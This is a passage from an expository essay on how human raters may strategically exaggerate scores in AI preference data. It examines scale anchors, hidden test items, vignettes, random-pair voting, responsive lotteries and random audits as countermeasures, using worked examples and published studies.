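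The more consistent raters weren't necessarily more accurate. A rater who gives 100 to every prompt that sounds dangerous is perfectly consistent, and so is a strategic rater who always gives the highest score. A consistency filter would keep both but could remove a thoughtful rater who hesitates between 60 and 80. The share of exaggerated ratings in the data could therefore rise. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves the reward model.

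One recent hypothesis is that stress from working for long periods on distressing material may also change how raters judge responses, and that raters in similar conditions may change in the same way. Averaging their ratings would not remove this shared shift, because averaging tends to cancel independent errors. So far, there is a plan for testing the hypothesis but no data.

Neither Ghafouri and colleagues nor Cai and Li varied what raters stood to gain or what raters knew about each other's ratings. Their results show that preference data contain unstable and careless answers, but cannot show how many paid raters or users exaggerate on purpose.

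### Separating strategy from style

An experiment could separate strategic exaggeration from extreme response style by changing the incentive while keeping the rated responses and the scale the same. Unlike extreme response style, strategic exaggeration depends on the other scores, the rule for combining them and the rater's stake in the result.

The first change is to show raters the others' scores. For the rater from earlier, who is one of three and wants a response to have a mean score of 3, the best report falls from 5 to 1 as the others' average rises from 2 to 4.

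An honest rater who learns from the others, or wants to fit in, would move toward their scores, while an exaggerating rater would move away from them. After seeing two 6s, for example, the honest rater might raise a 3 to a 4. The direction of the change is therefore more informative than its size. To measure the change, a researcher could randomly assign raters to groups with high or low existing scores and show them those scores. In experiments with the Borda count, participants manipulated significantly more when they learned the others' actual votes as well as their preferences, so the change should be large enough to detect.

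The second change is to replace the mean with the median and explain the difference to raters. This should reduce strategic exaggeration but leave a response style unchanged. In the Cyprus experiment, the average misreport fell from 17.0 to 2.8 points among participants near the middle of the group but hardly changed among those with the lowest and highest targets, so it is probably best to look mainly at raters whose opinions are near the middle. An extreme score that remains after the switch doesn't prove a response style, because a rater who can't affect the median has no reason to stop exaggerating.

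Third, a researcher could change the stakes by truthfully telling one randomly chosen group that its ratings will train a model and another that its ratings will only be used to study the scale. If the first group gives extreme scores more often, strategy is a possible cause. But higher stakes may also make people read more carefully, so the researcher also needs repeated items to check whether the groups differ in carelessness.

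| Cause of an extreme score | Others' scores shown | Median replaces mean | Stake removed | Same item repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic exaggeration | Moves to offset them | Shrinks | Disappears | Similar score |
| Strong honest opinion | Stays or moves towards them | Stays | Stays | Similar score |
| Extreme response style | Stays | Stays | Stays | Similar score |
| Careless answer | Stays | Stays | Stays or becomes more common | Score often changes |
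| Opinion made up on the spot | May move towards them | Stays | Stays | Score often changes |

The table cannot distinguish a strong opinion from a response style, because extreme ratings from either should persist under all three changes. Distinguishing them also requires raters to score responses on subjects they don't care about, where a response style should still produce extreme ratings but a strong opinion should not.

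Suppose raters use the ends of the scale for 40% of responses about tides, whether their ratings are combined by mean or by median. For responses about abortion, the share is 70% under the mean and 45% under the median. The 40% roughly measures response style. The 25-point drop on abortion between the mean and the median is the best estimate of strategic exaggeration. The 5 points by which abortion still exceeds tides under the median may reflect stronger opinions about abortion, or strategic raters who kept exaggerating because they could not affect the median.

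Such an experiment would need raters who care about the result, since people with no stake would behave the same way under either rule. It would also need several rounds with feedback, because a single round could miss much of the exaggeration that raters learn with experience. In the Karlsruhe experiment, a fifth of the proposals under the mean rule were honest in round one, and almost none were by round five.

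## Do fixed reference points on the scale stop exaggeration?

A developer who worries about exaggerated ratings could start by adding anchors, which are fixed references that give points on the scale their meaning. Without anchors, two people who think equally well of an explanation of the tides may score it differently on a scale from 1 to 5, because nobody has told them what the numbers mean. Developers use anchors mainly to make raters more consistent, but anchors might also discourage strategic exaggeration, because a rater who knows what the lowest score means has to claim something plainly false to misuse it.

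Suppose a rater is judging explanations of the tides written for a child. The screen could anchor the scale in any of these ways.

| Anchor | What the rater sees | What it fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Description of every level | 1 means "wrong about the cause", 3 means "correct, but too hard for a child" and 5 means "correct, and a child could follow all of it", with similar labels for 2 and 4 | The meaning of each score |
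| Example of every level | Five earlier explanations, one beside each score | The meaning of each score, without relying on wording |
| The rater's own best and worst | Three explanations, with an instruction to give the best a 10 and the worst a 0 before scoring the other | The range that each rater uses |
| Standard response | A textbook explanation with a score of 100, and a box for scoring each new explanation against it | The unit of measurement |

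Money can also anchor a scale, if raters state their preferences as sums they would pay.

### Descriptions and examples

Raters can still interpret short labels differently. In *To Rate or Not To Rate*, Wolfert, Girard and colleagues (2021) asked 130 people how human-like an animated speaker's computer-generated gestures were. The scale's five points were "not at all", "slightly", "somewhat", "moderately" and "extremely". Participants agreed with one another more when they compared two videos than when they used this scale, perhaps because one viewer's "somewhat" was another's "moderately".

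Examples seem to work better than labels as reference points. Chen, Weld and Zhang (2021), in *Goldilocks*, had crowd workers rate the toxicity of online comments on a slider from 0 to 1. One group saw text labels along the slider, and the other saw seven example comments already placed on it. Ten people in each group judged each comment. Their average disagreement, measured by the standard error of the ten ratings, was 0.073 with labels and 0.064 with examples. Examples also reduced disagreement from 0.064 to 0.055 when workers judged how filling the food in a photograph looked. Both reductions are about 13%.

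The examples did not make raters more moderate. The average distance between a worker's lowest and highest placements grew slightly, from 0.77 to 0.79 for comments and from 0.60 to 0.64 for food.

Anchors can also reduce drift, a gradual change in how one person uses the scale. Chen and colleagues found signs that workers repeated their ratings more reliably when they could see their own earlier placements. But some inconsistency remains. In *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (2017), people rated how positive or negative 3,207 words and phrases were, from −4 to 4, with example words at both ends and in the middle. When the same person rated a term twice, the two ratings differed 37% of the time, by an average of 1.27 points. They differed more often when more time had passed between the ratings.

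The largest gain in consistency came from a much more detailed guide. In *Rethinking MUSHRA*, Varadhan, Gulati and colleagues (2024) collected ratings of synthetic Hindi and Tamil speech from 492 listeners. Some gave each recording a single score from 0 to 100. Others used a scoresheet to count faults such as mispronunciations and skipped words, and to rate qualities such as rhythm and liveliness. A formula turned their answers into an overall score. With the scoresheet, the standard deviation of the scores was 43% lower in Hindi and 53% lower in Tamil. Some of this drop may come from the formula, since combining several answers tends to even out differences between raters.

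These four experiments measured consistency. None gave raters a reason to steer the result, so the experiments cannot show whether anchors reduce strategic exaggeration.

### The rater's own best and worst

Asking raters to give their best option the top score and their worst the bottom score stops some of them from using only part of the scale. Under this rule, the French voters who gave nobody the top grade would have had to give it to someone. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen (2018), in *Truthful Approximations to Range Voting*, argue that asking voters to score candidates from 0 to 1 makes no sense without some calibration of this kind.

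The drawback is that the scores no longer show how much a rater cares overall. Someone who sees only trivial differences between three responses must use the same range as someone who finds one excellent and another dangerous.

Raters can also still exaggerate the middle scores when the endpoints are fixed. Suppose a rater values responses A, B and C at 10, 6 and 0, and the developer picks the response with the highest total. The rater has to give A a 10 and C a 0, but can choose any score for B. The table shows two cases with four other raters.

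| Others' totals for A, B and C | Totals if B gets an honest 6 | Totals if the rater exaggerates |
|---|---|---|
| 12, 18, 25 | 22, 24, 25, so C wins | B gets a 10: 22, 28, 25, so B wins |
| 20, 25, 10 | 30, 31, 10, so B wins | B gets a 0: 30, 25, 10, so A wins |

The rater raises B to block C in the first case and lowers B to help A in the second. A rater who doesn't know the totals can use the expected-gain formula from the discussion of pivotal ratings. If every pair has the same chance $p$ of being in a close contest, honest scores give an expected gain of $152p$, while scores of 10, 10 and 0 give $160p$, about 5% more. If a close contest between A and B is more than 1.5 times as likely as one between B and C, the rater should give B a 0.

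With only two responses, one gets a 10 and the other a 0, so adding up the scores is the same as a majority vote, which is strategyproof (honesty is every voter's best strategy). Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen proved that with three or more options, no strategyproof rule for choosing the winner, even one that uses chance, can guarantee 94% of the highest possible total value.

### A standard response

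In *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents*, Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh (2020) had 77 crowd workers rate the readability and coherence of chatbots' replies. About half saw a reference reply with a score of 100 on both qualities, while the rest saw no reference.

The reference pulled scores towards 100. When workers judged readability and coherence on one screen, the average score was 72.9 with the reference and 58.9 without it. Agreement, on a measure where 1 is perfect, was also higher with the reference, at 0.92 instead of 0.74 for readability and 0.86 instead of 0.76 for coherence. When workers judged the two on separate screens, agreement on coherence was 0.73 with the reference and 0.15 without it, but agreement on readability was slightly lower with the reference. Some of the extra agreement may reflect a shared pull towards 100. Santhanam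 and colleagues could not tell whether the number or the text of the reference caused the effect, and they did not study strategic ratings.

Their scale had no upper limit, so a strategic rater could raise the mean as far as they wanted. Suppose two raters give a response 40 and 50, and a third wants the mean to be 100. On a scale that stops at 100, the third rater can raise the mean only to about 63. Without a limit, a score of 210 would raise it to 100. A scale that uses a standard response as its reference point therefore also needs an upper limit, or a rule for combining scores that gives less weight to very large numbers.

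### Why the incentive remains

In the earlier example of a rater who wants three scores to average 3, the best report depends on the other two scores, but not on what the numbers mean. If the developer labels 0 as "false or dangerous", a determined rater can ignore the label, and reporting a 0 still lowers the mean from 5 to 4.

Labels make a false report easier for someone else to recognise. A 0 for a dull but accurate answer might just reflect harsh taste on a bare scale, but on the labelled scale it means the rater has claimed that the answer is false or dangerous, which the developer can check. The speech scoresheet works similarly, since a listener who wants to lower a voice's score may have to invent mispronunciations that nobody else can hear. Its ratings of liveliness and rhythm are harder to check.

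False reports also stand out more when the other raters agree. For the best synthetic voice in Tamil, the standard deviation was 18.3 points with a single score and 7.9 with the scoresheet. A score 40 points below the mean would therefore have been 2.2 standard deviations away with the single score and 5.1 with the scoresheet. The examples in *Goldilocks* had a much smaller effect. For the toxicity ratings, a placement equally far from the mean would have been about 1.7 standard deviations away without the examples and 2.0 with them. With either the scoresheet or the examples, an honest minority opinion would stand out as much as a false one.

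An anchor may also make exaggeration feel less acceptable, because a rater may find it harder to justify calling a safe answer dangerous than giving it a harsh number. None of these experiments tested this. Anchors could also help a rater who is determined to exaggerate. That rater needs to guess how the others will score, and anchors could make those scores more consistent and therefore easier to guess.

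### Hidden items of known quality

A developer can check how raters use the scale by mixing in items of known quality. Audio engineers do this in a listening test called MUSHRA, defined in the ITU's international standard *Method for the subjective assessment of intermediate quality level of audio systems* (2015). Listeners hear an original recording, labelled as the reference, and score several processed versions of it from 0 to 100. The versions include an unlabelled copy of the original and at least two deliberately degraded copies.

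The ITU excludes listeners who score the hidden original below 90 on more than 15% of the test items. It also excludes listeners who score the better of the two standard degraded versions above 90 on more than 15% of them, unless so many listeners do this that the version may not sound degraded. For other unusual scores, the ITU recommends finding out why the listener gave them and removing only the errors.

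*Ready to Speak* (2026) adapted this test to AI responses read aloud by a speech program. In each of 20 trials, listeners heard a labelled reference answer, then scored a hidden copy of it and the answers of three AI systems. Listeners were told that the hidden copy should score close to 100, but 5 of the 20 submissions failed the check because the copy scored below 80 on more than a fifth of the trials.

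This check can catch people who aren't listening, but it doesn't limit the other scores. A listener who recognised one system's style and wanted it to win could score the hidden copy and that system at 100 and its main rival at 0, and still pass. Across the 14 actual listeners, the best system averaged 68.3 and the runner-up 55.9. If one listener whose scores matched these averages had instead given the runner-up 100 and the leader 0 throughout, the gap would have shrunk from 12.4 points to about 4.4.

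Hidden items can also exclude honest raters. Varadhan and colleagues found that Tamil listeners slightly preferred one synthetic voice to the human recording when they didn't know which was which. A listener with that opinion could fail a check that treats the human recording as best. For Hindi speech, applying the exclusion rule more strictly lowered the synthetic voices' scores and raised the human recording's, but did not change their order.

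Labelling the reference had a larger effect. In the standard Tamil test, the best synthetic voice scored 13.8 points below the human recording. When the researchers removed the label but kept the hidden copy, the gap fell to 2.1 points.

Hidden items may be more useful for detecting extreme response style. If nearly everyone gives certain explanations of the tides about 60 out of 100, a rater who keeps scoring them close to 0 or 100 probably has this style, because a strategic rater with no stake in how tides are explained has no reason to avoid 60.

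A developer may not be able to use hidden test items to catch a strategic rater on the subjects that rater cares about, because there may be no agreed score to check against. People disagree, for example, about how good an answer on abortion is.

### Correcting scores with vignettes

Survey researchers use a related method to correct answers instead of excluding them. Respondents rate anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of fictional people, on the same scale they use for themselves. In *Correcting bias in self-rated quality of life*, for example, respondents rated the health of a person called Jo in three scenarios, and then their own. If someone rates even the sickest Jo as "fairly healthy", giving themselves the same rating is weaker evidence that they are in good health.

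*Using Anchoring Vignettes to Adjust Self-Reported Personality* describes one way to make the correction. The method replaces a person's rating on a five-point scale with a position from 1 to 7 relative to their own ratings of three vignettes. A rating below the lowest vignette becomes a 1, a rating equal to it becomes a 2, a rating between the lowest and middle vignettes becomes a 3, and so on, up to 7 for a rating above the highest. People sometimes give two vignettes the same rating or put them in the wrong order, and then more than one position can fit.

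A developer could do the same with three fixed explanations of the tides, one weak, one middling and one strong. Suppose all four raters below think a new explanation is exactly as good as the middling one.

| Rater | Weak | Middling | Strong | New explanation | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generous | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Strict | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Exaggerates about the new explanation | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
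| Exaggerates about the fixed explanations | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The correction makes the generous and strict raters' scores match, as it should. But it cannot undo exaggeration by the third rater, who scores the fixed explanations honestly and the new one falsely. The fourth rater would honestly score the fixed explanations 2, 3 and 4, but raises all three to make the new one look worse. Those false scores affect the new explanation's score only because of the correction.

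*Reporting heterogeneity in the associations between personality and health problems* explains that the method depends on two assumptions. Everyone must understand a vignette as describing the same level of health, and each person must judge the vignettes and themselves by the same criteria. A strategic rater deliberately violates the second assumption.

Even honest respondents can violate both assumptions. *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior amongst adults* used objective measures to test them among people aged 50 and over in eight African and Asian countries, and found that neither held between countries. The assumptions can also conflict. According to *Challenges and lessons learned from using anchoring vignettes*, a detailed description helps everyone understand a vignette in the same way, but may make it harder for respondents to identify with the person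 in it, so they might judge that person by a different standard than they use for themselves. This conflict should matter less for ratings of AI responses, because the fixed items are the same kind of item as the new ones. These studies examined honest differences in how people use a scale, and did not test whether vignettes can correct deliberate exaggeration.

### Ordering by comparison, anchoring by rating

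Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, used ratings only to fix the scale and let comparisons decide the order. They recruited 15 experts to judge 150 Chinese paintings, with five experts for each of three types of painting. The experts first scored each painting from 1 to 5 on five aspects, such as composition and brush technique. Each level had a written description, and the experts could look at reference paintings in a side panel at any time. After a two-day break, they compared the paintings in pairs.

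Even with both kinds of anchor, the experts used the scale very differently. The share of 1s and 5s ranged from 10% for one expert to 81% for another. Some of this variation may reflect the different types of painting. Strategy is an unlikely explanation because the experts had no obvious stake in the results. They agreed more in their comparisons (0.795) than in their ratings (0.697), on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement.

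To combine the two, the researchers chose up to six anchor paintings for each aspect of each type. These were paintings that the experts had scored most consistently, with up to two each at levels 2, 3 and 4. The researchers then ran the comparisons through Elo, a rating system from chess in which a painting gains points when it wins and loses points when it loses. After each pass through the comparisons, they moved every anchor painting part of the way back to the value that matched its expert score:

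$$q_i \leftarrow q_i + 0.15\,(\bar{q}_i - q_i)$$

Here $q_i$ is the painting's current Elo rating and $\bar{q}_i$ is its target. An anchor painting whose rating had drifted to 1,600 from a target of 1,500 would move back to 1,585. Finally, an S-shaped function converted the Elo ratings to scores from 1 to 5.

Zhao and colleagues also calculated the scores with an extended Bradley-Terry model. The two sets of scores differed by an average of 0.157 points with the anchors and 0.282 without them. The anchors therefore made the result depend less on the choice of method, but this is not evidence that the scores were right.

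The researchers did not test this design against strategic raters, but it would limit what those raters could gain from an extreme score. With at most six anchors for each aspect of each type, no more than 90 of the 750 combinations of painting and aspect could serve as anchors. The numerical scores for the rest have no direct effect on the result. An expert who gave a painting a 1 to lower its position would mainly make its scores less consistent, so the researchers would be less likely to choose it as an anchor. The expert could still lower its position by choosing against it in the comparisons.

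The design would be harder to use for AI responses. The experts compared paintings only with others of the same type, and each type had its own anchors. Raters of AI responses usually compare only answers to the same prompt, so each prompt might need its own anchors. On a contested prompt, raters may not agree closely enough about any answer for it to serve as an anchor.

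## What changes if the responses finally compared are drawn at random?

Raters gain from exaggerating partly because they can guess which comparisons their scores will decide. A developer can make guessing harder by choosing the comparison at random after the scores are in. Suppose five raters each score four explanations of the tides. The developer then draws two of the explanations and uses the scores only to decide between them. The winner goes into the training data, and the two explanations that weren't drawn are not used, however well they scored.

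The idea goes back at least to Gibbard (1977), who described it for elections in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*. Voters rank all the candidates, an official draws two candidates at random, and the one that more voters rank above the other wins. Gibbard called this "Scheme 2", Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen call it random-majority, and Electowiki, a wiki about voting systems, calls it *Random Pair*. The wider family of procedures, in which the draw may also pick three or more options, has no settled name, and "random final comparison set" is just a description.

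AI developers already draw pairs at random, but they do so before anyone has judged them, so the draw determines which pairs raters compare, and every judgment counts. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) used this method as its baseline for collecting comparisons and found that it performs much worse when the budget for labels is small. If the final set is instead drawn after raters have judged all the responses, the draw determines which of their judgments count.

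### Two ways to count the scores

If the developer picks the winner of the drawn pair by adding up everyone's scores, the earlier rater, who values four responses at 10, 7, 4 and 0, still does best with scores at the ends of the scale, because each extra point is worth as much as the last. The draw only divides the rater's chance of swaying each comparison by six, because there are six possible pairs. If the totals of every pair are equally likely to be close, scores of 10, 10, 0 and 0 do 19% better for the rater than honest ones, the same as without the draw.

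The random draw can even make strategic rating worse. Without the draw, a close race between C and D for third place is irrelevant because neither will win, but the draw makes that race matter whenever C and D are drawn. A rater who expects A and B to have similar totals, and C and D to have similar totals far below them, does best to report 10, 0, 10 and 0 for A, B, C and D, which puts C above B even though the rater prefers B.

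Suppose instead that each rater casts one vote for whichever of the two drawn responses they scored higher, so the size of the gap no longer matters. As Gibbard pointed out, a false ranking can now change the result only if it puts the two drawn responses in the wrong order and the rater's vote decides between them. The response the rater likes less then wins, so a rater can lose by misreporting the order but can never gain.

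Scoring A, B, C and D as 10, 10, 0 and 0 now works against the rater. Tied scores express no preference, so the rater has no vote in two of the six possible pairs, A and B or C and D.

This way of counting also defeats the trick from the earlier example, in which two of five raters made A win by falsely choosing C over B. If the developer draws one pair, the two raters' false votes can affect only the contest between B and C, which B still wins by three votes to two. A wins only when the draw pairs it with C, so it wins one time in three whether or not they lie.

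Each rater's scores count only as a vote for one response over the other, so the strength of a preference is lost. A rater who finds A slightly clearer than B has the same vote as one who thinks B is dangerous. If three raters mildly prefer an answer with a joke in it and two find the joke cruel, the answer with the joke wins. Raters also have no reason to score accurately beyond putting the responses in the right order. Scores of 10, 9, 8 and 0 produce the same votes as 10, 7, 4 and 0, so a developer who reads the 8 as a measure of quality may be misled.

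A false order also doesn't always hurt the rater under this rule. If the other four raters agree on a pair, the fifth rater's order doesn't change the result. Some raters might then misreport anyway, as participants in the Karlsruhe experiment did. The developer can remove this freedom by drawing a rater as well as a pair and using only that rater's order. Anyone who misorders two responses then risks getting the worse one, whatever the others report. However, the developer ignores the other four raters each time.

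### Why the final set is usually a pair

If three responses are drawn and the one with the most first-place votes wins, raters can again gain by misreporting their preferences. A rater whose favourite among the three has no chance of winning would do better to vote for their second choice.

Gibbard proved that this difficulty is general. If a rule turns voters' rankings, without ties, into a winner or into chances of winning, and no voter can ever gain by misreporting, the rule must be a random mixture of two kinds of procedure. One kind depends on only one voter's ballot, and the other restricts the result to a fixed pair of options. Drawing a random pair is a mixture of procedures of the second kind. A developer who collects rankings and wants a complete guarantee against strategic voting therefore has few choices besides random pairs and random raters.

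Gibbard called such mixtures "grossly defective" as a way for a community to decide. For example, if five raters rank four explanations of the tides and all put A first, C or D still wins when those two are drawn at random for the final comparison. The economist Salvador Barberà was more optimistic and thought the class of possible rules was quite rich.

The result also depends on who supplies the responses. Suppose there are four responses, only one of them is bulleted, and a majority prefers it to each of the others. It wins whenever it is one of the two the developer draws, which happens half the time. If someone adds a near-copy, seven of the ten possible pairs include a bulleted answer, so a bulleted answer wins 70% of the time. Electowiki lists this reward for adding similar options among the method's faults. It would matter in AI training, where a model can easily write several answers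 in the same style.

### How a lottery can recover the strength of a preference

Feige and Tennenholtz, in *Responsive Lotteries*, found a way to make raters reveal how much they prefer one option to another without paying them. In a responsive lottery, a person reports a value for each option, a formula converts these values into each option's chance of winning, and a draw picks the winner. Feige and Tennenholtz looked for formulas under which a person does best only by reporting honestly.

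Their simplest example has three options. Rescale the rater's values so that the best response is worth 1 and the worst 0. The middle one is really worth $v$, but the rater reports $a$. The quadratic lottery gives the three responses these chances:

$$P_{\text{best}} = \frac{4-a^2}{6}, \qquad P_{\text{middle}} = \frac{1+2a}{6}, \qquad P_{\text{worst}} = \frac{(1-a)^2}{6}$$

They add up to 1 for any report. The worst response is worth nothing to the rater, so the expected value of reporting $a$ is

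$$V(a) = \frac{4-a^2}{6} + v\,\frac{1+2a}{6}$$

The slope of this function, $(v-a)/3$, is positive when the report $a$ is below the true value $v$ and negative when it is above, so the rater does best by reporting $a = v$.

Raising the report shifts some chance of winning from the best and worst responses to the middle one. At a report of 0.5, half of that chance comes from the best response and half from the worst. At 0.9, nine tenths of it comes from the best. The rater is therefore trading a gamble worth $a$ for a response worth $v$, and should stop raising the report when $a = v$.

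Suppose the middle response is really worth 0.6.

| Reported value | Best wins | Middle wins | Worst wins | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (honest) | 60.7% | 36.7% | 2.7% | 0.827 |
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0% | 0.800 |
| 0 | 66.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 0.767 |

Exaggerating in either direction leaves the rater slightly worse off. The loss is $(a-v)^2/6$, so reporting 0.7 instead of 0.6 loses the rater less than 0.002 on a scale where worst and best are 1 apart. A rater who enjoys making a point, or who just likes round numbers, might ignore a penalty that small.

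For more than three responses, Feige and Tennenholtz suggest drawing three at random after the rater has reported, rescaling the scores for those three, and running the lottery on them. The final set is then random, but the result still reflects how strongly the rater prefers one response to another. For the rater with values of 10, 7, 4 and 0, honest scores produce a winner worth 7.68 to the rater, averaged over the four possible sets of three. Scores of 10, 10, 0 and 0 produce one worth 7.42, about 3% less, whereas the same ballot gained the rater 19% when scores were added up.

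The lottery has to be applied to one rater at a time, so with several raters, the developer would draw one at random and use only that person's scores. This shrinks the penalty, since a rater in a group of five has only a one-in-five chance of being drawn.

The argument assumes that raters compare gambles by their expected value. A value of 0.6 means the rater is indifferent between getting the middle response for certain and taking a gamble with a 60% chance of the best response and a 40% chance of the worst. Feige and Tennenholtz acknowledge a well-known debate about whether real people's choices fit this theory. Someone who dislikes risk more than the theory allows might report a higher value for the middle response, because this makes the worst response less likely to win. When raters vote on a random pair, they only need to prefer the better of the two responses drawn.

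Raters may also regret being honest. If the rater in the table reported 0.6 and the worst response won, they would wish they had reported 1, which would have ruled it out. Feige and Tennenholtz recommend using only a few options, perhaps four, and giving each person a slider for each option and a pie chart of the winning chances that updates as they move the sliders.

They also show that a developer can mix the lottery with a rule that picks the rater's favourite. The favourite then wins more often, but the rater has less reason to be careful about the other scores. There are infinitely many lotteries of this kind. They are closely related to scoring rules, which reward forecasters for reporting honest probabilities. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (Frongillo and Kash, 2012) covers both with one theory.

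### What honesty costs

Drawing the final responses at random lowers the average quality of the winner, because the draw sometimes leaves out the best response. Suppose even that all the raters agree that responses A, B, C and D are worth 10, 7, 4 and 0. A vote on a random pair picks A half the time, B a third of the time and C otherwise, for an average of 8. Adding up honest scores would always pick A, so the random draw loses a fifth of the achievable value. With ten responses that everyone ranks the same way, the best one would win only 20% of the time.

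Disagreement can make the loss much larger. Suppose 100 raters judge ten responses. Of these raters, 49 like only A, 49 like only B and two like only C, and each response is worth 1 to the people who like it and almost nothing to anyone else. Those who like B or C put A last, and those who like A or C put B last. A and B then each lose by 51 votes to 49 to every other response, except possibly to each other. One of them wins only if the draw pairs them, which happens one time in 45. On average, the winner pleases about 1.2 raters, whereas a response chosen at random without looking at the ratings would please ten.

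Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen studied this kind of worst case in general. They rescaled each voter's values to run from 0 to 1, then asked what share of the highest possible total value a rule guarantees on average, whatever the voters' preferences. With many voters, doubling the number of options roughly halves this guarantee for a random choice and cuts it to about a quarter for a random pair.

With three options and many voters, the guarantees are closer together.

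| Rule for three options | What it uses | Guaranteed share of the best total |
|---|---|---|
| Pick an option at random | Nothing | 33% |
| Majority vote on a random pair | Everyone's order | About 50% |
| A random voter's favourite | One voter's first choice | About 50% |
| Best strategyproof rule based on rankings | Order only | Between 61.6% and 64.1% |
| Quadratic lottery for a random voter | One voter's scores | 61.8% |
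| The same lottery 71% of the time, a random voter's favourite otherwise | One voter's scores | More than 66% |

The last row shows that it helps to know how strong preferences are. A rule based on one random voter's scores guarantees more than any strategyproof rule based on everyone's rankings. It is unknown how much closer a strategyproof rule could come to the 94% ceiling mentioned earlier.

The guarantee is better for small groups. With three options and three or four voters, voting on a random pair guarantees two thirds of the best total, and no other strategyproof rule based on rankings guarantees more. This matters for AI training because developers often have only a few people judge each prompt, as in the HelpSteer projects.

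With many options, consulting one voter is safer than drawing a pair. *Maximization of Relative Social Welfare on Truthful Cardinal Voting Schemes* (Lee, 2013) proposed a rule that picks a voter at random and, half the time, chooses that voter's favourite. Otherwise, it chooses at random from the voter's top options. The number of top options is the cube root of the total, so with 27 responses it would be three. Doubling the number of options lowers the rule's guarantee by a little over a third. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen had already proved that no strategyproof rule based on rankings can have a guarantee that falls more slowly as the number of options grows.

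All these guarantees are for worst-case preferences. Ordinary disagreements about chatbot answers probably fall between the two extremes, but nobody seems to have measured where.

### Keeping the ordinary count and checking at random

A developer could avoid most of the loss by using the draw only occasionally. *Truth-revealing voting rules for large populations*, by Núñez and Pivato, proposes keeping an ordinary voting rule but, with a small probability, replacing it with a random check. The check draws one voter and two options at random, and that voter's ballot decides between them. The paper compares this to tax audits, which can deter evasion even when rare.

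Suppose 1,000 raters rank four responses and the developer runs the check 5% of the time. The chance that the check picks a particular rater and a particular pair is about 1 in 120,000. If the rater has similar stakes in the check and the ordinary count, ranking that pair honestly is better only when the chance that misordering it would change the count is below 1 in 120,000.

Núñez and Pivato proved that in large enough groups nearly everyone will find honesty best, even with very rare checks, as long as voters believe the chance of a near-tie falls faster than the group grows. This condition holds, for example, if voters act independently and everyone expects a clear winner, but it can fail if voters think two options are evenly matched. If each of 1,000 raters were equally likely to favour either of two responses, the chance of an exact tie would be about 2.5%, roughly 3,000 times the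 risk from the check.

The paper treats such evenly balanced beliefs as unrealistic for large societies, but they may be realistic in AI training. The prompts on which raters most want to steer a model are often those on which opinion is divided, and a group of five raters is far too small for the theorem to apply.

A check that uses only the order of the scores would not stop a rater from raising a 7 to a 10. For rules that use scores, Núñez and Pivato make the check compare gambles as well as single options. Suppose the rater values A, B, C and D at 10, 7, 4 and 0, and the check compares B for certain with an 80% chance of A and a 20% chance of D. The gamble is worth 8 to this rater, so the check would select it if the scores were honest. If the rater has raised B to a 10, the check selects B, which is worth only 7.

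### Paying for one decision out of many

Experimental economists have also used random draws to encourage participants to take every question seriously. Giving a prize for every answer would be expensive, and each prize might change how much people want the next. Instead, they ask many questions, draw one at the end, and pay according to the answer. *Eliciting a Ranking*, a sample screen for such experiments, asks participants to rank a list of options and tells them they will receive whichever of two randomly picked options they ranked higher. It explains that because any two could come up, the way to get what they prefer is to rank the whole list truthfully.

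*Constrained preference elicitation* (Azrieli, Chambers and Healy, 2021) shows that if every pair has some chance of being drawn, a participant with strict preferences has a definite reason to report their whole ranking honestly. The participant doesn't have to think the pairs are equally likely, or even have a clear idea of the odds. The result extends to groups whose members all receive the same outcome, which is closer to the position of people rating responses for a shared model.

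Getting honest answers can be harder when a developer asks for only part of a rater's ranking than when it asks for the full ranking. Suppose a developer wants to know only which of three responses is worst, and promises to use one of the other two, each with a 50% chance. This works if raters believe that the chances are exactly equal. But a rater who suspects that the draw favours some responses may name the wrong one, because doing so could slightly raise the chance that the developer uses a response they like very much. Azrieli and colleagues showed that when people may hold different beliefs about the odds, the only questions that reliably get honest answers are those that ask people to pick their favourite from a list, with one of the picks then honoured.

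Experiments on how people choose between products offer some evidence about ratings. Participants typically rate a large set of items, sometimes on a scale from −10 to 10, and then choose between pairs of them. At the end they receive the item they chose in one of the pairs, but their earlier ratings often have no consequences. *Incentivized and nonincentivized liking ratings outperform willingness-to-pay in predicting choice* reports that ratings predicted people's choices better than the amounts they said they would pay, whether or not the ratings had consequences.

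The result suggests that people can give useful ratings without an incentive. It is also evidence against using money as an anchor. But these participants were choosing only for themselves. They had no reason to exaggerate because there were no other raters to outweigh, so the study cannot show whether a random draw would restrain people who do exaggerate.

### Why a reward model is not a random draw

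Training a reward model may look like a random draw on a huge scale. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) points out that voters in an election judge all the options, while raters judge a few responses and the reward model must then score others that nobody has rated. Raters do not know which prompts users will send or which responses the reward model will have to compare, so they might seem to be in the same position as a voter who doesn't know which two candidates will be drawn.

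A false vote on a random pair affects only that pair. If the rater from earlier, who slightly prefers bullet points, votes for bullets where plain text reads better, the vote can only make the worse answer win. When the same vote is used to train a reward model, it also raises the reward for bullet points in answers to thousands of other prompts, so a rater who cares more about those answers than about the one on the screen gains by voting falsely.

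Suppose a developer follows the procedure exactly for every prompt. Five raters rank four responses, a draw picks two, and the majority's choice becomes the "chosen" response in the training data. No rater can get a label they prefer on any single prompt by misreporting. But the reward model learns from all the labels together, so a rater can still misreport to promote a general feature of the responses. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes the developer's task as choosing incentives, sampling and aggregation so that the whole system withstands manipulation, and a random draw secures only one step of that task.

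The guarantee would still hold if the options were finished products. A developer might ask raters to score four versions of a model, draw two at random, and release the one that more raters scored higher. If the developer never trained on the scores, each rater would do best to score the versions in their true order of preference. The drawback is that a version everyone thought best would be released only half the time. Few companies would accept that, though they might accept a rare random check.

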